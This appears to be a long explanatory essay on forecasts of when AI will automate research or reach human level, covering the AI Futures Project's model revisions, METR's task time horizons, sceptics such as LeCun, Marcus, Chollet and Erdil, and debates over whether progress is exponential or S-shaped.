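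The November change was much larger. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past to work out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. December's biggest correction had lowered the estimate of this speedup.

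In the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later in simulations that also had a smaller speed-up, of 1.2 times, in May 2026. These dates come from a small share of the model's simulations, and the analysis reached no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

Simpler extrapolations gave similar results. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and projecting the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. These estimates are less fragile than the filtered simulations, but they still depend heavily on recent data from one company. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but considered these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

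Outsiders can check little of this evidence. In December Kokotajlo wanted regular, high-quality measurements of coding uplift, which didn't exist, and mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates. In August the authors thought that Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their own uplift. invertedpassion (2026) notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that METR's report omits many data points that Anthropic would not let it share, and that Anthropic was about to go public.

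### Others who moved in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his separate estimate of the risk that AI takes over, which allows for a slowdown. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

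Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had shortened his own forecast a few days before. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, because he thinks automated AI research will compress many years of progress into one. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI and well short of what that group calls superintelligence.

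These forecasts do not independently confirm one another. Patel cites the same METR report as the AI Futures Project, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. Mowshowitz thinks many people were reacting months late to evidence they already had. He agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

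Forecasters with late medians can also see a substantial chance of early arrival. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median for full automation, but he sees around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. The statement concerns the automation of AI research, not human-level AI in general, and the signatories call the resulting acceleration hard to predict. It gives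 no date or probability, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to a forecast for 2027, though some signatories went further in personal comments.

### Does the model add precision to guesses?

Many of the numbers behind a date as precise as February 2027 are guesses, and running more simulations doesn't improve them. The AI Futures Project agrees that nobody should trust its model completely, but argues that forecasters who don't use a model are also guessing, only less openly. With a model, readers can see which assumptions matter, and the project's website lets them substitute their own. The project's best guess is also that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

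The reply is convincing as a defence of modelling, but not of dates given to the month. The forecasters could find and fix the error about diminishing returns because they had written down their assumptions, which is much harder with a hunch. It is less clear that their manual adjustments improve the forecasts. In both 2025 forecasts, Lifland set his date later than the model's output to allow for unknown errors. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, both adjustments will have made his forecast worse.

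## The cases for a later arrival

People often confuse two arguments for later dates. One is that current methods lack something essential, so giving them more compute and data won't produce human-level AI. The other is that AI may soon be very capable, but people will keep doing most work for much longer. A laboratory discovery could supply what is missing within a year and still do little to speed up hospitals, courts or payroll departments.

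Sarma and colleagues also separate capability from deployment, and they add a dispute over how fast capability will grow. Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes when a system with particular abilities will exist from when it will affect the physical world. Someone can be sceptical about one of these questions without being sceptical about the others.

### What current methods may lack

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018 for work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then left to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first round, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He thinks language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

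1. Human-level intelligence requires understanding the physical world well enough to predict what an action will do.
2. Text contains only a narrow and abstract part of that understanding.
3. Language models learn by predicting the next word. This works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict.
4. Training on text alone will therefore never produce human-level AI.

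LeCun backs the second premise with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, word-sized pieces of text of about three bytes each. That is nearly all the public text on the internet and comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight alone.

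The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one LeCun draws. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes of visual data and learns almost nothing, while a textbook of a few megabytes can contain years of other people's work. Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes and still develop human intelligence, although touch and movement may teach them much of the same physics. LeCun's conclusion also covers only training on text. Developers now train leading models on images as well, and on tasks through reinforcement learning, so he could be right about text alone and still be wrong about the systems that companies are building.

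LeCun's comparison with driving is more persuasive. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Presumably a few hours are enough because the teenager has spent years learning how objects move. LeCun wants to give AI the same background through "world models", systems that learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions.

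On the same visit, LeCun said that AI only replays existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. Kokotajlo's argument that automated researchers could discover the missing methods therefore applies to world models too. LeCun replies that AI advances gradually, field by field, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear. But he assumes that research will continue at roughly its present pace, which is the point in dispute.

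LeCun's own date isn't especially late. In October 2024 he said that getting such systems to work would take years, if not a decade, which means the mid-2030s or earlier. The reports from Seoul give no new date. His argument would be seriously weakened if a scaled-up language model could run a robot that tidies a kitchen it has never seen, without any training for the job. A robot that did this using a world model would support his argument.

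Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticized neural networks since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argues that they generalize well to cases similar to their training examples but badly to very different ones. More data covers more cases, but new ones keep arising, so larger models will still make strange errors. People avoid many of these errors by using abstract rules that apply even to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who understands addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Marcus concludes that reliable general intelligence needs explicit symbols and rules, probably combined with neural networks.

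Many current AI systems combine the two by writing and running programs, or by submitting proofs to a checker that applies the rules of logic. In 2025 Marcus cited models that use such tools as evidence for his position. He has a point, but accepting it makes his argument a much weaker reason to expect a late date. If companies can add the missing ingredient by connecting a language model to a code interpreter, its absence will not delay them for long.

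Marcus has at least said in advance what would count against his view. In a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, he listed ten tasks and predicted that AI would manage fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Others are much harder, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus would find a loss hard to explain away, but a win would be weak evidence about jobs, because AI could fail enough of these tasks for Brundage to lose and still do most office work well.

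François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that people measure AI progress badly. They look at skill at particular tasks, which is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. People keep meeting unfamiliar problems at work, so a system that needs vast practice for each skill is not close to human level, however many skills it has.

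Chollet built a test, now known as ARC-AGI, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 the company's o3 model scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems in a way earlier models could not. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

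That puts Chollet, long a leading critic of scaling, at around 2030, earlier than the AI safety leaders who forecast 2033 at their February 2026 summit. He still thinks pretraining larger models would not have been enough, and he may well be right. But developers found another method within a few years and could do so again.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online store with tens of thousands of them. This could be a good test of what remains of Chollet's objection, that AI learns inefficiently. The objection will no longer apply, at least to games, if AI learns each one in about as many hours of play as a person needs, but it will still hold if AI needs thousands of hours per game.

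### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The question behind this result was about a method and did not mention a date, although the result is often cited as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expects a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2030 would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who expects AGI in 2100. The result is also compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, since two decades leave plenty of time to develop new methods.

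"Current AI approaches" was vague even then. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months earlier, and some respondents may have counted it as a current approach while others had only larger pretrained models in mind. The difference matters because Epoch AI attributes the acceleration since then to reasoning models. Respondents who meant pretraining alone can say that progress came from elsewhere, as they expected. The results are harder to reconcile with the view of respondents who included reasoning models, since developers have kept scaling those models and the results have kept improving. The majority would be clearly wrong only if a company built AGI by scaling up the methods of early 2025, and those methods have changed enough that people would probably argue about whether a system had been built that way.

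Doubts about current models do not always lead to a late forecast. Patel calls the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", but he treats the automation of AI research as a separate question and still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Erdil's median of 2040

Erdil doubts that automated research will have such dramatic effects. Patel interviewed Erdil and Kokotajlo together in November 2026, expecting a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

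Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better AI. The effect depends on how long this loop runs before it fizzles out. A long run might compress ten years of progress into six months.

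Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in a long run. In the conversation he put the chance of one over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. (Patel's summary gives 20% for such an explosion before 2029.) Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought this gap was fairly small and that society needs a workable plan in either case. They also agreed that antagonizing China is a mistake if a global treaty will be necessary. They disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause development.

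Erdil's 2040 median for full automation is a poor summary of his forecast, which combines two very different scenarios. He gives a 20% chance to an explosion in the next two years, before 2029. If such an explosion would certainly lead to full automation by 2040, it accounts for 20 points of the 50% probability he gives to 2040 or earlier, which leaves 30 points for every other route. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 is then only 30 / 80, or about 38%, and his median should move later. He sees a sizeable chance of a very early date and otherwise expects to wait until well into the 2040s or beyond.

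His forecast used to be much later. The show notes for Patel's 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, then his business partner, include a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean the mid-2050s. The change is about 15 years, although AGI and full automation may not be quite the same event. Another chapter is called "Even reasoning models lack animal intelligence", so his earlier case seems to have overlapped with LeCun's. A revision this large suggests he was too confident in his earlier forecast, and it is a reason to treat 2040 as provisional.

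Events before 2029 will only partly settle the matter. Suppose a reader finds the two men equally credible and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If there is no explosion, their credence in Erdil's view should rise only to about 62%, since Kokotajlo also saw a good chance of that outcome. If there is an explosion, their credence in Kokotajlo's view should rise to about 71%. The clearest early evidence against Erdil would be a company whose models improve several times faster than before while its supply of chips barely grows.

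Besides the video games, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Kokotajlo was more careful in the conversation itself, calling the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and mentioning 2028 and 2029 as alternatives.

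### Slow organizations and fast technology

Erdil's dispute with Kokotajlo is mostly about how quickly AI will improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they think it will take a long time to transform society because people and organizations change more slowly than models do.

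Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cuts discovery to a day, patients still wait eight years, so a speedup of more than a thousandfold in one stage shortens the whole process by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing could also become faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulations, and which rules would have to change. They don't see slow testing as a reason to dismiss AI.

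This differs from doubting the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", in contrast to the idea of AI as something like a separate species. When GPT-5 disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone drawn to their view by the disappointment might have misunderstood it. A better model would count against LeCun's view if it came from scaling language models, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect better models.

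Their argument therefore gives little reason to change a forecast of HLMI, which concerns feasibility, not adoption. A person could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues write about organizations and still expect HLMI in 2030. They would expect the effects on jobs, medicine and economic growth to come later, and many people mean those effects when they ask when AI will arrive.

Kapoor and colleagues also make a separate argument about capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks whose results a computer can check and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. Patel changed his mind partly because of AI's progress on checkable tasks and what he thought it implied for AI research. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with him about how far that progress carries over to open-ended work. They plan to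 repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents start to write good papers, that would prove this view wrong, but it would not affect the argument about slow organizations.

The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe apply unevenly. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and professional bodies before it can reorganize. An AI company can change how it does research in a week, and a new firm can build itself around AI from the start, with no old departments to rearrange. Slow institutions may therefore hold back the use of AI in medicine much more than they hold back AI research. If a heavily regulated industry changed radically within a year or two of AI becoming good enough, that would be evidence against their view.

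Narayanan argues that even AI companies will run into a human bottleneck. He was responding to a chart in which Anthropic grades how far AI has automated the company's work, with nothing yet at the highest level. He points to software engineering, where many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, he writes, yet they still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also thinks researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so the field as a whole could learn less even as each researcher produces more.

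From this, Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs will bring no sudden jump. He expects AI to do whatever people can specify as a task, and people to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. The software precedent gives this some support, but he admits that it is no guarantee, and companies have had little time to reorganize around AI that writes their code. The prediction is weaker if "the work in between" means whatever AI can't yet do, because some of that work will then remain by definition until AI can do all of it, and the definition gives no indication of when that will be. A company could test the claim by taking people out of a whole process, such as developing and maintaining a product, and comparing the results with those of a similar team that kept them. If quality held up and output jumped, Narayanan would be wrong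 about that kind of work.

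## Whether progress is linear, exponential or neither

Narayanan expects no sudden jump in what AI can do, while Patel expects an avalanche. Charts could support either view, because the shape of AI progress depends on what is measured. Progress across the same series of models can look nearly linear on one measure, S-shaped on another and exponential on a third.

### How loss falls as compute grows

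Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities for every token in a long text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

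In 2020 a group of researchers including Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that loss falls as a power of training compute. In its simplest form this scaling law is L = A × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and b are constants. (Fuller versions add a minimum loss, since nobody could predict every word of a text.) The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05 and the loss starts at 1, the law gives these figures:

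| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

If a company multiplies its compute by ten every two years, each row is two years after the one above. Its spending on compute grows exponentially, but the loss falls almost linearly, flattening slightly over time.

Ability need not improve linearly when loss does. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, that of GPT-4 at 0.91, and that of a later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, at 0.76. The typical probability of the right next token therefore rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. But over a passage of 100 tokens these gains multiply, making the whole passage about ten billion times as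 probable.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not how capable a model with that loss will be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore allows that exponential growth in effective compute could make capability grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between.

### Why benchmark scores trace an S

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. The quarterly scores are then 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91, 95 and 98%. The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but the score rises slowly at first, then by up to 17 points a quarter, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

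Todd admits that he didn't fully appreciate this when he made his forecasts in 2025. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter, even though both are two points. Doubling the odds from 10% takes a rise to almost 20%. Near the top, a few points again make a large difference, and a rise from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds.

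In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Between those two scores, the odds (problems solved per problem missed) doubled about every two months. One more doubling would raise the score only from 94% to 97%, so anyone looking at the score alone might conclude that progress had stalled.

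Epoch AI avoids the ceiling on individual benchmarks by combining many of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the log of the odds of a correct answer rises in proportion to the gap between them. Harder benchmarks can then take over as models master the easier ones. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A straight line on this index means that the odds of answering a typical question correctly multiply by a constant factor each year. It doesn't mean that AI becomes more useful by the same amount each year, and nobody knows how much more useful a ten-point gain makes a model at work.

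### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The current set has 228.
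2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
3. The AI attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task. In the original version, the log of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the log of the length rises.
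5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Suppose an AI has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and each halving of the task's length doubles those odds. Its chance of success is then 67% on two-hour tasks and 80% on one-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Comparing one company's 50% figure with another's 80% figure would therefore be misleading.

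The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks with very different results. Among tasks close to its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the current tasks. Five of them show the trend:

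| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

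The longest 80% horizon on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Mythos preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May, doubled that to about three hours. METR also warned that day that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It next updated the chart in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer, and open-ended tasks on which models did worse.

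### What the critics dispute

The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same, so this drop of about a fifth came from changing the test. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Long tasks are the weakest part of METR's task set. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human completion times for five of those and estimated the rest. This is largely why the confidence intervals are so wide. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom, a gap of about two doublings, or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. To address this, METR built more long tasks in January and again in November.

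The human times are uncertain too, since METR treats an average of a few attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but it would not change the trend's slope if it affected all models equally. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, because their times would understate how hard those tasks are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

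Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal increases in difficulty. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found it nearly linear over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rises at all. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

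Their result could mean that the fast trend since 2024 somewhat overstates progress, because the leading models crossed the easy stretch around then. But horizons kept doubling quickly above that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months on average. The wide intervals in the table make this figure rough, but it is much closer to four months than to seven.

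The most damaging criticism is that models' time horizons are much shorter in ordinary work than on METR's test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate recent models' horizons on METR's test, then compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

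METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human testers know no more about the project than a new employee would. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A gap of 33 or even 133 times is within the range it had warned about. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

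Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. The slower growth matters more than the gap, because it would mean METR's doubling times don't carry over to real work. However, the evidence is four months of data from one company, compared with horizons that Naam inferred from another index. A year of such data from several companies would be much stronger evidence than any METR results from a fixed set of tasks.

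### From three hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from an 80% horizon of 3 hours, the horizon has to grow 56-fold, which takes 5.8 doublings because 2^5.8 is about 56. Counting from May 2026:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 months | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | 41 months | October 2029 |

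The projected date depends more on the assumed doubling time than on the starting point. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. Switching between doubling times of four and seven months moves it by a year and a half. The newsletter Understanding AI made a similar extrapolation when GPT-5 was the leading model. It assumed a doubling every six or seven months and projected month-long tasks in 2028.

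The LEAP panel forecast much slower progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours was only 2.4 doublings away when the survey opened. The experts' date implies a doubling time of roughly 20 months, about three times as long as in METR's slowest trend. They might have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but by the end of the survey the Mythos result had already accounted for one of the 2.4 doublings.

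If AI reached the one-month mark, it would succeed on 80% of well-specified software projects that take a newcomer a working month, but it would still be some way from replacing the newcomer.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

All of these dates depend on the horizon continuing to double. If the horizon has a ceiling, its growth will eventually flatten into an S-curve, which is very hard to detect in early data. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). The logistic divided by the exponential is 1 − L/K, so the logistic falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%.

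Suppose the 80% horizon can never exceed 31 hours, less than one working week. At 3.1 hours, it would be a tenth of its ceiling and 10% below the exponential, while METR's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. No statistical method could find the ceiling in such data. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would take another 13 months to reach half its ceiling, when the exponential forecast would be double the actual value, and it would never reach the working month that the exponential predicts for 2028.

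Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are measured in minutes, so the latest models, which have the longest horizons, account for nearly all of the total. Missing a 173-minute horizon by a fifth adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds only 11. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every model the same weight, and found that an exponential explained 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that data alone can't rule out either curve.

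Later models have overtaken the simple logistic curve from Ge and colleagues. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. Theirs reached its midpoint around June 2025, when newly released models had horizons of 95 to 110 minutes on the tasks they used, so its ceiling was probably a little over 200 minutes. The Mythos preview managed tasks of 186 minutes at 80% success, and its 50% horizon must be well above that.

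METR rejects logistic curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because tiny differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason not to publish a ceiling, but it is not a reason to think that none exists.

Ge and colleagues' argument is stronger than their fitted curve. They treat capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, and prove that if the curves start at staggered times, the product keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. In their account, pretraining drove the early growth, and reasoning took over as gains from pretraining slowed. If they are right, continued exponential growth depends on developers finding new methods. They have done so often enough so far, but METR's chart doesn't guarantee that they will find the next one.

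### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Of the eight types of curve it tested, the best fit across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards fit the data almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

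The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

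An acceleration can also happen once and then stop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI down by company and finds that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, so Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had already suggested that the METR trend became faster because companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning until it caught up with pretraining. If so, progress would jump ahead by less than a year and then continue at its old pace. METR's report on Anthropic instead favours the explanation that AI is speeding up its own development, which would imply very different dates for human-level AI.

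### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in pretraining is the progress to track, because most AI methods merely harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge body of text. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

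A scaling law predicts a slight slowdown when compute grows steadily, so something must have changed. OpenAI might have used much more compute, found much better training methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. On that chart, the bend would disappear if OpenAI had only used more compute and remain if it had found better methods.

The older line summarizes the decline before 2026 poorly, because most of it came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. "Seven times faster" therefore compares the recent decline with a long pause. The pause fits Ge and colleagues' view that progress in pretraining had flattened, but the drop since February counts against the idea that it had reached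 a limit.

The pause may also explain the drop. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. This is plausible, and Cotra and Denain's two lines are not enough to distinguish it from a lasting acceleration.

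The measurements may also be unreliable. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so a better model could show the same loss as before. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some of the pause is an illusion and the bend is less sharp than it looks.

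Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Anyone who tracked only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving, even though they gained the ability to reason during that period.

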